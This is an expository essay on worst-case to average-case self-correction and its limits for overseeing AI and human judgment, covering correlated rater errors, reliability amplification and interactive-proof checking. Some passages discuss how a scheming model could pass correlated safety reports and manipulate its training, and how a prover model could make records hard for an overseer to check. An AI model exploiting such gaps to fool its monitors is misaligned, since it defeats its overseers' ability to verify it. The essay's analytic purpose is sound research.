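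Feigenbaum and Fortnow extended this to whole classes of problems, including PP and MODmP. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently. PP contains questions such as whether more than half of all candidate solutions to a puzzle are valid, and MODmP contains questions such as whether the number of valid solutions fails to be divisible by m. To answer a PP-complete question, the reduction translates it into permanents, randomizes the matrices, and translates the results back into questions of the original kind. The reduction for MODmP needs an extra step because only m different numbers exist modulo m, too few to determine a polynomial of high degree. It moves to a larger finite field and writes each element of that field as a small matrix of numbers modulo m.

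The same paper gives reductions for complete problems in PSPACE (problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory) and EXPTIME (problems it can solve in exponential time). Theorists believe that these are much harder than the scheduling and puzzle problems that usually count as intractable. So difficulty doesn't prevent self-correction, and we can't rule it out for judging a study just because that task is hard.

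Every yes-or-no function has a reduction, but its questions are about a different function. Suppose f depends on n yes-or-no facts, written as ones and zeros. Its *arithmetization* is a polynomial g that agrees with f on those inputs and is also defined at all other numbers. For example, "A and B" becomes ab, and "A or B" becomes a + b − ab. Since g has degree at most n, the answers to n + 1 random questions about g determine the value of f at a given input x.

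In principle, this covers human verdicts. If 30 yes-or-no facts described a study completely, 31 questions would be enough. But the questions would be about studies in which, for example, blinding has the value 37 and the control group has the value 82. The polynomial has a value for such a study, but no rater could supply it. Calculating that value from verdicts on real combinations of facts could take 2³⁰ questions, about a billion.

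### The limit for NP-complete problems

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. One example is whether a hospital can fill all its shifts without breaking any staffing rule, since a valid rota proves that it can. NP-complete problems include *SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem has a nonadaptive random self-reduction unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses to its third level.

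This hierarchy extends NP with questions that alternate between "is there" and "for every", such as whether there is a move that wins against every reply. Each further alternation adds a level. Most theorists believe every level contains problems that the levels below it don't, though nobody has proved this. A collapse to the third level would mean that the levels above it contain no new problems.

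The proof assumes that a reduction exists and uses it to certify "no" answers. Suppose the reduction asks ten queries and, in each of the ten positions, 30% of the random queries have the answer "yes". A prover claims that no valid rota exists for some list of shifts. The verifier runs the reduction 9,000 times with fresh coin tosses and sends all the queries to the prover, who must attach a certificate to every "yes". The prover can therefore lie only by answering "no" when the true answer is "yes".

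If a valid rota exists, the prover must lie at least once in nearly every run to hide it. That makes about 9,000 lies, and at least one of the ten positions must contain about 900 of them. The verifier expects about 2,700 yeses there but gets only about 1,800. It rejects if the count is 2,100 or less, which practically never happens with honest answers. The verifier needs to know the 30% figure in advance, but condition 2 ensures that one figure per position holds for every input of the same length. Given this small amount of advance information, an NP-complete problem would then have short proofs of its "no" answers as well. Earlier results show that the hierarchy would collapse in that case.

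The argument requires the queries to have the same distribution for every input. Bogdanov and Trevisan later removed this restriction, as their survey *Average-Case Complexity* explains. Their result covers any nonadaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to the average case of a problem in NP. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) concludes from this that SAT has no nonadaptive self-corrector unless the hierarchy collapses.

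Adaptive reductions are harder to rule out. A lie in an early round changes the later queries, and the new queries may contain enough extra yeses to hide the lie. Feigenbaum and Fortnow could control this effect only when the number of rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. These results also don't cover reductions that examine the program's code instead of treating it as a black box.

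The broader question, still open, is whether every problem in the polynomial hierarchy would be easy on all inputs if every such problem were easy on average. Under that assumption, the best known result, by Shuichi Hirahara, gives algorithms that take about 2 to the power n/log n steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, which is still far from polynomial. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that a positive answer is equivalent to a particular relation between two problems about compressing data, and that the usual black-box arguments can't establish that relation.

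Some problems in NP have worst-case to average-case reductions. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists the discrete logarithm, quadratic residuosity (whether a number is a square modulo another) and certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, all known reductions of this kind start from problems whose "no" answers also have short certificates, so these problems are unlikely to be NP-complete.

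None of this applies directly to raters, because the theorem covers precisely defined problems with inputs of unlimited length, and nobody has shown that judging methodology is NP-complete in any useful sense. But some questions overseers might ask do contain NP-complete problems, such as whether any sequence of events would let a supplier keep the payment without delivering. A general nonadaptive corrector for such questions probably doesn't exist. A corrector for judgments about studies would have to use some special property of those judgments.

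### Searching for relations automatically

For about 40 years, experts derived random self-reductions by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) presents Bitween, a system that searches for them. Bitween runs a program on random numbers x and r and on the combinations x + r, x − r and x · r. It then forms products of up to two or three of the resulting values and uses linear regression to look for an equation relating these products. It drops terms with negligible weights, converts the remaining weights to simple fractions, and uses algebra software to check whether the equation is an exact identity.

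The system's best-known find is for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which neural networks use to turn any number into a value between 0 and 1. From 15 random samples, Bitween found the first known reduction for it:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

The equation can be explained with odds. If we read σ(x) as a probability, the corresponding odds are eˣ, so adding r to the input multiplies the odds by eʳ. For example, if σ(x + r) is 4/5 and σ(r) is 2/3, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 2 to 1 for x, so σ(x) is 2/3.

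On a benchmark of 80 functions from science and machine learning, the regression version found reductions for 43. Another version lets a language model propose new kinds of query and test them with Bitween's tools. With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, it found reductions for 64 of the 80 functions (80%). For example, it found that f(x) = exp(x²) satisfies f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)), which no combination of the standard queries can express. Without the tools, the same model covered 64% of the functions, and 172 of its equations failed verification, compared with 26 when it had them. Bitween with Claude also succeeded on all 17 additional functions of matrices and other algebraic objects. ChatGPT 5.5 contributed to the theory by suggesting the algorithm and proof strategy for Asadi and colleagues' faster quantum reduction.

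However, an exact identity isn't always enough for self-correction. One of the listed relations concerns softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities and doesn't change when the same r is added to every number. The query (x + r, y + r) always has the same difference between its entries as (x, y). If a program is wrong whenever that difference is between 2.9 and 3.1, every query for such a pair gives a wrong answer. The paper's definition of a random self-reduction requires each query to be uniform over all inputs, so this symmetry doesn't qualify. Adding a random r also can't completely hide x when the inputs are ordinary numbers. If r lies between −10 and 10, a query of 18 means that x is at least 8.

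When Bitween finds no reduction, one may still exist, since the relation might need other queries or products of more terms. Applying the search to verdicts on studies would raise a more basic problem. Bitween needs inputs that it can add or multiply and a formula for f to check its equations against, but a study is a document, and nobody has a formula for the right verdict.

### Rewording the question

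Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 students to caffeine tablets or a placebo. They compare exam results after adjusting for how long each student slept during the trial. Caffeine shortens sleep, so the adjustment removes part of the effect they set out to measure. Many raters might see the adjustment as a sign of care and find no serious flaw, which would be a persistent error.

The linear corrector would query x + r. To do the same for the caffeine trial, an overseer would need a study that looks like a random draw from the literature, but whose verdict can be combined with the verdict on another random study to determine the verdict on the trial. Nobody knows how to construct such a study, so the overseer would have to try something simpler.

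One could change the names, the numbers and the order of presentation. If the rewording preserves the design, the right answer stays the same, so the relation between the right answers is exact. Taking a majority vote is also easy. But the queries don't have the right distribution, because every version is still a trial that adjusts for sleep, and raters who approve of that adjustment will approve every version.

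Better rewording can't solve this. If rewording always preserves the right answer, every version of a flawed study is still flawed, so none of them can also be a version of a sound study. Condition 2 then fails, because it requires the queries for flawed and sound studies to have the same distribution. The discrete logarithm avoids this problem because the random mask changes the answer by a known amount. To do the same for a yes-or-no verdict, the overseer would need an edit that reverses the verdict, and would toss a coin to decide whether to apply it. Adding a flaw to a sound study is easy, but repairing a flawed study requires finding the flaw, which was the original task.

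Couteau and colleagues found a precise version of this problem in systems of linear equations, Mx = y. Fully disguising the matrix M would require a matrix multiplication, which takes too long, so their method again moves away from M in small random steps. For 100 × 100 matrices modulo 3, ten steps can reach at most 3²⁰⁰⁰ of the 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible matrices. Suppose an oracle is wrong on all of these and right on every other matrix. Its error rate is at most 3⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, but the method fails on M every time. The reduction therefore works for almost every matrix, but not all. Rewordings, like randomized smoothing, always stay close to the original.

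### Splitting it into parts

An overseer could instead ask separate questions about random assignment, blinding, sample size, missing data and statistical analysis, and call the study flawed if any part is. This relation between the parts and the whole isn't exact, because a small sample and a long list of outcomes may each be acceptable but together make a chance finding likely.

The queries don't have the right distribution either, because they come from the study itself and not from a random draw. Somebody has to ask whether the adjustment for sleep was appropriate, and raters who misunderstand such adjustments will get that question wrong. An adversary can predict the questions, so it doesn't help that the raters' errors are set in advance.

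Combining the answers is also unreliable. If a study has 12 parts and raters wrongly object to a sound part 5% of the time, independently, 46% of sound studies receive at least one false objection. Requiring two objections would reduce false alarms but miss studies with a single fatal flaw. If the errors are correlated, the right rule for combining answers depends on how they are correlated. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* identifies the lack of a good way to aggregate correlated evidence as one reason oversight methods based on decomposition may fail.

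Even an exact rule for splitting a question into smaller ones of the same kind wouldn't guarantee self-correction. SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, has such a rule, because a formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when it has one with the first variable true or one with the first variable false. Yet SAT almost certainly has no nonadaptive self-corrector. Splitting can still be worthwhile because raters may be better at narrow questions, which would lower the error rate but not correct the remaining errors.

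### Comparing it with random other studies

Comparisons add some real randomness, because the overseer draws 100 studies at random from the literature and asks whether the caffeine trial is better than each one. Suppose quality is a single score and the worst 30% of studies are the ones with serious flaws. Then a study is seriously flawed if it would win fewer than 30% of such comparisons.

But a study with a serious flaw may still rank well overall. A large, careful trial with one fatal mistake in its analysis may be better than most studies in every other respect. So the exact relation doesn't hold unless raters already know how much weight to give that mistake. The overseer also has to know the 30% figure, which requires reliable verdicts on many other studies.

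The caffeine trial appears undisguised in every comparison, and only the other study is chosen at random. The addition program in the previous section had the same defect, since its first query always started with x. Suppose the trial belongs among the worst 10% of studies, but the adjustment impresses raters so much that they place it above 60% of studies. It will then win about 60 of the 100 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons it will win about 6,000, so the extra comparisons make the wrong answer more precise.

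### Judgments with more structure

Despite these failures, judgments about studies may have a random self-reduction. The sigmoid function's went undiscovered for decades. A random self-reduction is more likely for judgments that follow some rule, even if the people making them sometimes misapply it.

Among human judgments, additive scores come closest to allowing this kind of correction. Suppose a reviewer answers 30 yes-or-no questions about a study, each answer has a fixed weight, and the right overall score is the sum of the weights. Amireddy and colleagues' corrector for linear functions on strings of zeros and ones then applies exactly. Every query it makes is a possible set of answers to the 30 questions. It tolerates nearly 25% wrong scores, wherever they occur, so a rater who overvalues one combination of answers would do no harm.

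The 25% figure, however, applies to uniformly random checklists, many of which describe strange studies, such as a trial with a placebo but no control group. Raters may do much worse on these than on checklists from real studies. The scores must also be exactly additive, apart from the errors. Correction is useful only while the weights are unknown, because once they are known a computer can add them up without a rater. Even then, correction starts from a completed checklist, and a person still has to judge whether the answer to "was the adjustment appropriate?" should be yes or no.

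Rankings offer a weaker relation: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This helps when errors are scattered. Suppose a study belongs in 300th place out of 1,000 and raters get a random 5% of comparisons wrong. Comparing it with all the others would put it at about 320th place. But errors that concentrate on one study can move it anywhere. Its 999 comparisons are only 0.2% of all 499,500 pairs, so raters could get every one wrong and still have an overall error rate of 0.2%.

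Applying rules to stated facts often involves arithmetic, which does allow correction. Suppose a contract lets the seller terminate if the buyer pays more than 30 days late. The number of days is one date minus another. A corrector can disguise both dates with independent random shifts, just as it disguises the inputs to an addition program, and then recover the correct number of days from the answers. This would correct a miscalculation, but a computer can count days without a rater's help.

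A rater may also misread the rule. One who thinks the clause means working days will give the wrong verdict for every gap from 31 to 42 days, whatever the dates are. No known reduction corrects this error. Shifting both dates by the same random number of days leaves the right verdict unchanged, but it also preserves the gap, so the rater makes the same mistake again. The softmax relation similarly preserves the difference between two numbers.

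## Random errors and shared errors in human judgment

When nobody knows how to turn a question into random other questions, an overseer can still ask it again or ask more people. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. The caffeine trial wrongly adjusted for sleep, and raters could misjudge it in three ways.

*Fresh noise* varies each time someone asks the same question. A rater skims the methods section and misses the adjustment, but would notice it on another day. A *private error* persists but belongs to one person. A rater who accepts any trial with a placebo will approve this trial every time, even if most colleagues don't. A *shared error* persists and is common to most raters. If most of them learned that adjusting for more variables is always safer, most of them will approve the adjustment.

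### How much a majority vote removes

Suppose 11 raters answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 1.2% of questions.

Suppose the average error rate is still 20%, but nine in ten raters err on each of a particular 5% of the questions, the difficult ones. Those questions account for 4.5 of the 20 percentage points, so raters err on about 16.3% of the rest, where their errors are still independent. A majority vote of 11 raters is wrong on nearly all of the difficult questions but only 0.4% of the rest. Overall, it is wrong 5.4% of the time, and adding raters only brings that figure closer to 5%.

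| Errors averaging 20% | One rater asked 11 times | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 1.2% | 1.2% | Practically 0% |
| Private errors | 20% | 1.2% | Practically 0% |
| Nine in ten raters err on the same 5% of questions, other errors private | 20% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

In his 1785 jury theorem, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that as the number of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter's probability of being right is above 1/2, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below 1/2. The raters in the last row are right 80% of the time on average, but the theorem applies to each question separately. On the difficult 5% of questions, each rater is right only 10% of the time, so extra raters make a wrong majority verdict more likely.

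The size of the majority doesn't help identify wrong verdicts either. On a difficult question, the typical vote among 11 raters is ten to one for the wrong answer. Verdicts on which at least ten raters agree are wrong 7.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for all verdicts.

A self-corrector can rely on a majority vote over a single program's answers because it runs the program on new random inputs for each vote. Raters on a panel all judge the same question, so only differences between the raters can make their errors independent.

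### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a form of voting for AI systems called *reliability amplification*. He wanted to build a capable system by combining many calls to a weaker one, but errors accumulate as calls are combined. If a result depends on ten decisions that each have a 1% chance of going badly wrong, it goes wrong nearly 10% of the time. Reliability amplification is meant to reduce the failure rate again each time calls are combined.

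In the simplest version, the overseer draws three agents at random, each with a 1% chance of being malicious. The agents talk, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The chance that two or more are malicious is about 0.03%, while the chance that exactly one is malicious is about 3%. With exactly one malicious agent, the scheme depends on the two good agents recognising each other's proposals as good. If they can't, and the choice is effectively random, the overall failure rate stays at 1%.

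This recognition is harder than comparing the outputs of three copies of a program, because there may be many acceptable actions. Christiano gives the example of agents choosing at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, since a much more capable malicious agent could steer the discussion toward a mistake the others can't see.

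The calculation assumes that whether an agent fails depends only on which agent is drawn, not on the question or the other two draws. If some questions make 90% of agents fail, at least two of the three will fail on those questions 97% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single agent. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called *security amplification*. Errors that human raters share belong to that problem.

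### Which kind of error people make

An experimenter could separate the three kinds of error by asking many people the same questions, with known answers, and asking them again some weeks later. Changed answers would reveal fresh noise. Stable errors would be private if different people made them on different questions, and shared if many people made them on the same ones. UK AISI gives no measurements for its claim that judges' biases are highly correlated, but recent experiments on oversight use parts of this design.

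In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each choice, then saw the answer of GPT-4, a model from 2023. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

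The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants ended up right on 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than someone who always agreed with the model. Their research also made them more confident in the model's wrong answers. Many took a lack of contradicting evidence as support. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The list was of limited use because, on the questions the model got wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its points likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

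If everyone had copied the model, all 106 people would have been wrong on the same 12 questions, and a vote among them would have been no more accurate than one person's answer. They didn't copy it completely, since they moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong. But their beliefs depended more on the question than on the person. A question one standard deviation harder than average cut the odds that participants gave to the right answer by a factor of about 2.3, whereas a difference of one standard deviation between participants changed those odds by a factor of only 1.3. Shared errors would produce this pattern, although questions that left everyone guessing would contribute to it too.

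In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with an older model, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Participants who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, adds that the opposing arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. This suggests that an overseer can weaken a shared error by changing what raters see, even when adding raters would not reduce it.

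Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Much of the advantage could be explained by participants answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy makes the pair do better than either alone, but the person repeats the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves.

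All these participants were laypeople given specialist questions, so experts might defer less. But experts also make persistent errors, which audits have found in the answer keys they write for AI tests.

### Errors in the experts' answer keys

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review the questions and answer keys of six physics tests. The reviewers found flaws in 30 of the 50 questions in one set, written by experts in condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 questions they checked in another. On the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard academic questions, the model GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of 202 questions. Reviewers attributed 86 of those failures to the question or its key, and eight to the model.

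Many of the flaws are ambiguities or missing assumptions, so these figures don't measure how often people judged wrongly. But some answer keys are wrong. One gives −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, where the right answer is 2 − √2. This looks like one person's slip that nobody caught. Another key says that a weight on a spring with friction returns to its resting position soonest at a certain level of friction, called critical damping. That is true only if the weight must not overshoot, because with less friction it can arrive sooner and swing past. Textbooks often leave out this condition, so many physicists would probably make the same mistake.

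*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks (2025)* contains a clearer case of a repeated error. Many answer keys treat a constant percentage rate as a constant amount. If a machine worth $1,000 loses 10% of its value each year, it is worth $729 after three years, but someone making this mistake would write $700.

Copying can also make one person's error look like a consensus. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels in seven AI tests and found that some came unchanged from older datasets. Two tests with the same wrong answer may therefore reflect only one person's judgment.

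Agreement between raters is weak evidence of which kind of error they make. In the 20% example, two independent raters would agree on 68% of questions, and two raters with the shared errors would agree on 73%. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, two physics PhD students independently reviewed each of 196 rejected answers and chose whether to blame the test (the question or answer key), the automatic grader, or the model. The two reviewers chose the same label for 140 answers (71%), and most disagreements were about whether to blame the grader or the test. They agreed in 89% of cases on whether the model had made the error. However, all reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have led some of them to the same conclusion.

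Even experts can overlook errors in their own work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems with solutions from specialists in theoretical physics. They first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they and the specialists rechecked these cases, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra had been right in all of them. Graded against the corrected solutions, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems.

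The disagreement revealed an error that the specialist hadn't noticed, which is how independent judgments should work. But the method can't find an error that the specialist and the model share. Ansari and colleagues' review of four of their six tests had the same limitation, because it covered only questions on which the original grader had rejected the model's answer. If the model repeated a mistake in the answer key, the grader accepted the answer and no reviewer looked at the question.

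Datasets for research on oversight may also understate how often experts struggle. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains solutions in which experts marked the errors. The experts considered 212 of 220 surgery items clear enough to use, but only 120 of 192 Lojban items. For these subjects, the tests also left out sentences on which the experts had no majority verdict. These exclusions make the answer key more reliable but remove many of the questions on which human judgment is weakest.

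### When the evidence comes from AI

If one AI system produces all the evidence, its errors may be even more strongly correlated. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan in which AI agents research whether the next model is safe. The final product is a probability that the next model isn't *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). In one example, ten research reports each provide some evidence of safety, but all rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten can fail together.

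Suppose a scheming model has a 50% chance of looking safe in each report. If the reports were independent, it would look safe in all ten about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the shared theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming model always looks safe. The model would then look safe in all ten reports about 5.1% of the time, roughly 50 times as often. A hundred more reports based on the same theory would hardly reduce this figure.

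Human researchers also share theories and methods, and the same people may review all their work with the same biases. AI agents can share weights, training data and training methods as well. For example, agents that learned from the same reward model inherit its systematic errors. Agents can also produce far more reports than people can, and the links between those reports become harder to trace. Comparing reports two at a time may not reveal how they depend on each other. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the results match, any two of the three results are independent, but any two determine the third.

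Selecting a few key reports would simplify the calculation, but if an AI agent selects them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgment of which reports matter. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every report that assumed this was impossible would lose its value at once.

The paper doesn't measure how correlated AI and human errors are, so its comparison is a prediction. A few model mistakes reported in *TheoPhysEval* are consistent with that prediction. On a problem set in four-dimensional spacetime, models from Google and the Chinese company Zhipu both used formulas from a paper about five dimensions without adapting them. Without internet access, those two models and one from DeepSeek all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors,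 but two examples can't show how common this is or whether human physicists would have made the same mistakes.

### Multiplying the bounds on single checks

An overseer can also get some independence by choosing the questions at random. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats a language model as the prover and a person as the verifier. In its main example, the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, the model cites the relevant records, and the organiser compares them with the originals. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

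If there are 100 requirements and the schedule violates at least one, each draw has at least a 1% chance of picking a violated requirement. Suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least 90%. A faulty schedule then fails each round with a probability of at least 0.9%, so it passes with a probability of at most 99.1%. These bounds multiply, so the chance that it passes all n rounds is at most 0.991ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5% at 332 rounds.

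A correct schedule must also survive all those rounds. Its guaranteed chance of doing so is also a product, found by multiplying together each round's chance that the model answers adequately and the organiser checks correctly. If that chance is 0.9 per round, the product is almost zero after 332 rounds. Even if the model always answers well, the organiser would have to make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks to accept a correct schedule 90% of the time.

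Results are much better when one check can catch a large share of errors. The random test for matrix products catches a wrong product at least half the time. Using assumed values for human reliability, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Someone who multiplied the matrices directly might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, because mistakes are more likely in the full calculation.

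The rounds don't have to be independent. The chance of passing them all is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. Multiplying the bounds for each round is therefore valid if each one holds after every possible history of the conversation. This is a strong requirement, and an average success rate is not enough to show that it is met.

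The raters who share errors on 5% of questions are each wrong 20% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, three of them would all be wrong on 0.8% of questions, but the true figure is 4.1%. When two raters are wrong about a question, it is probably one of the difficult ones, and the third is also wrong 62% of the time. To apply the theorem, an overseer would have to use the raters' reliability on the worst question that could come up, which is 10%, instead of their average of 80%. If everyone is always wrong about some question that could come up, the theorem gives no guarantee.

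A person could plausibly be highly reliable, even in the worst case, at comparing two times in a schedule, but not at judging whether an adjustment for sleep was appropriate. The model can also lower reliability without lying, by presenting accurate records in a way that makes them hard to compare. The organiser may ask follow-up questions about suspicious entries, but only the randomly drawn checks have a known chance of finding a conflict, so using half the rounds for follow-up questions roughly doubles the number of rounds needed.

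Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on people. They report simulations in which a second model acts as the verifier, without the random checks the method prescribes. The results show that a verifier's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on harder questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the verifier accepted 15% of wrong first answers and 67% of right ones on a set of graduate-level science questions, counting only cases where the prover never changed its answer. On harder questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, the same verifier accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones.

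## Estimating the error rate without an answer key

The correctors for linear functions and polynomials work only if the error rate δ is below some limit, such as 1/4 for the two-query method, so someone has to establish that it is. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-tester does this for programs by checking a program's answers against each other, using very little outside information.

### Testing a program against itself

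Take a program P that is meant to multiply by 17 modulo 100. The tester draws x and y at random and checks whether

P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y).

Correct answers satisfy this equation for every pair, so a failure means at least one of the three answers is wrong. Each of the three inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the test fails on at most a fraction 3δ of pairs. If it fails on 6% of pairs, δ is at least 2%.

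An upper limit on δ is harder to get, because wrong answers might happen to fit together. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show how far this can go. If the test fails on a share q of pairs, and q is below 2/9, then P agrees with some exactly linear function on all but at most a share 2q of inputs. The proof uses the self-corrector. For each x, every possible y casts a vote, P(x + y) − P(y), and g(x) is the value with the most votes. When q is below 2/9, the winner gets more than two thirds of the votes at every x. For any x and y, there must then be some z for which these three equations all hold:

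- g(x) = P(x + z) − P(z)
- g(y) = P(x + y + z) − P(x + z)
- g(x + y) = P(x + y + z) − P(z)

Adding the first two gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), so g is linear. It is also close to P, because wherever g(x) differs from P(x), at least half the votes also differ from P(x), and each of those votes is a failed test.

The limit of 2/9 can't be raised. A program that rounds numbers modulo 9 to the nearest multiple of 3 fails on exactly 2/9 of pairs, yet it disagrees with every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs.

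Passing the test therefore shows that P is close to some linear function, but not that the function is the right one. A program that multiplies by 67 instead of 17 passes every time, even though it is wrong on every odd number. Under the formal definition in Magniez's *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*, a tester for a class of functions has to accept any program that is close to any member of the class.

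Warmbrand describes a further check that programs like this one need, the *neighbour test*, which draws a random z and checks whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 17. The program that multiplies by 67 fails it every time. The test requires one right answer from outside, f(1) = 17. Checking only P(1) wouldn't be enough, because P could be right at 1 and compute the wrong function everywhere else.

For modular multiplication, a tester that runs about 6,900 linearity tests and 192 neighbour tests has a 99% probability of passing a program with an error rate up to 1/864, and of failing one with an error rate of 1/16 or more. Between those rates, it may pass or fail the program.

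One known value is enough because there are only 100 linear functions modulo 100, and each has a different value at 1.

### Relations between judgments

Correct judgments must also satisfy relations. "Does this study have a serious flaw?" and "Is this study free of serious flaws?" should get opposite answers. Comparisons between studies must be *transitive*, meaning they fit a single ranking. Probabilities must obey the usual axioms, so the chances of rain and no rain add up to 1.

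Violations give a lower limit on the error rate, as they do for programs. If raters contradict themselves on 6% of studies when asked both questions about flaws, at least one of the two answers is wrong each time, so at least 3% of their answers across the two wordings are wrong. This limit doesn't apply to the first wording alone, because all the mistakes might be in answers to the second.

Language models often fail such tests. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple logic questions and reformulated each in four ways, using changes such as double negation. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but got all five versions right for only 60.3%. Putting a question in the passive voice did little harm. The worst results came from replacing a statement with its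 contrapositive, such as changing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's probabilities for a given set of questions satisfy every implication of the probability axioms. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, at the odds a forecaster has stated, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. One exists exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated numbers. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in a certain range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two ranges together. The first two numbers add up to 0.7833, about 0.033 less than the third. Even if that gap were split evenly among the three numbers, each would be off by about 0.011, so at least one must be wrong by at least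 that much, whatever the right probabilities are.

Across 15 models, the average of this minimum distance ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so its contradictions were mostly persistent errors, and averaging repeated answers helped only a little. The contradictions nearly disappeared when the model was given all 14 questions about a stock at once, which made its answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

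An overseer can test judgments for transitivity even where nobody agrees on the right answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 60 sets of choices. Only 36 sets fitted any ranking, even by a lenient standard that allowed nearly half of a model's probability to go against the ranking. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of transitivity violations, in 26 of 30 cases. When they averaged each model's choices, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the individual sets. An overseer who pools raters' answers before testing them could miss contradictions in the same way.

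*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that models violate transitivity more often when the items are close in quality, where mistakes usually matter least. Partly for this reason, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) concludes that inconsistency does not reliably show how well a model's judgments recover human rankings.

### Consistent and wrong

More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) reports the same tendency among people in three forecasting tournaments. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes two gold standards for judgment, agreement with the truth and consistency with logic and probability theory.

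But the correlation depends heavily on the test. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks on models from that year. On one set of questions, consistency about conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at 0.92. On another set, models that were more consistent about an event and its negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate. A model can pass the negation check perfectly by answering 50% to every question.

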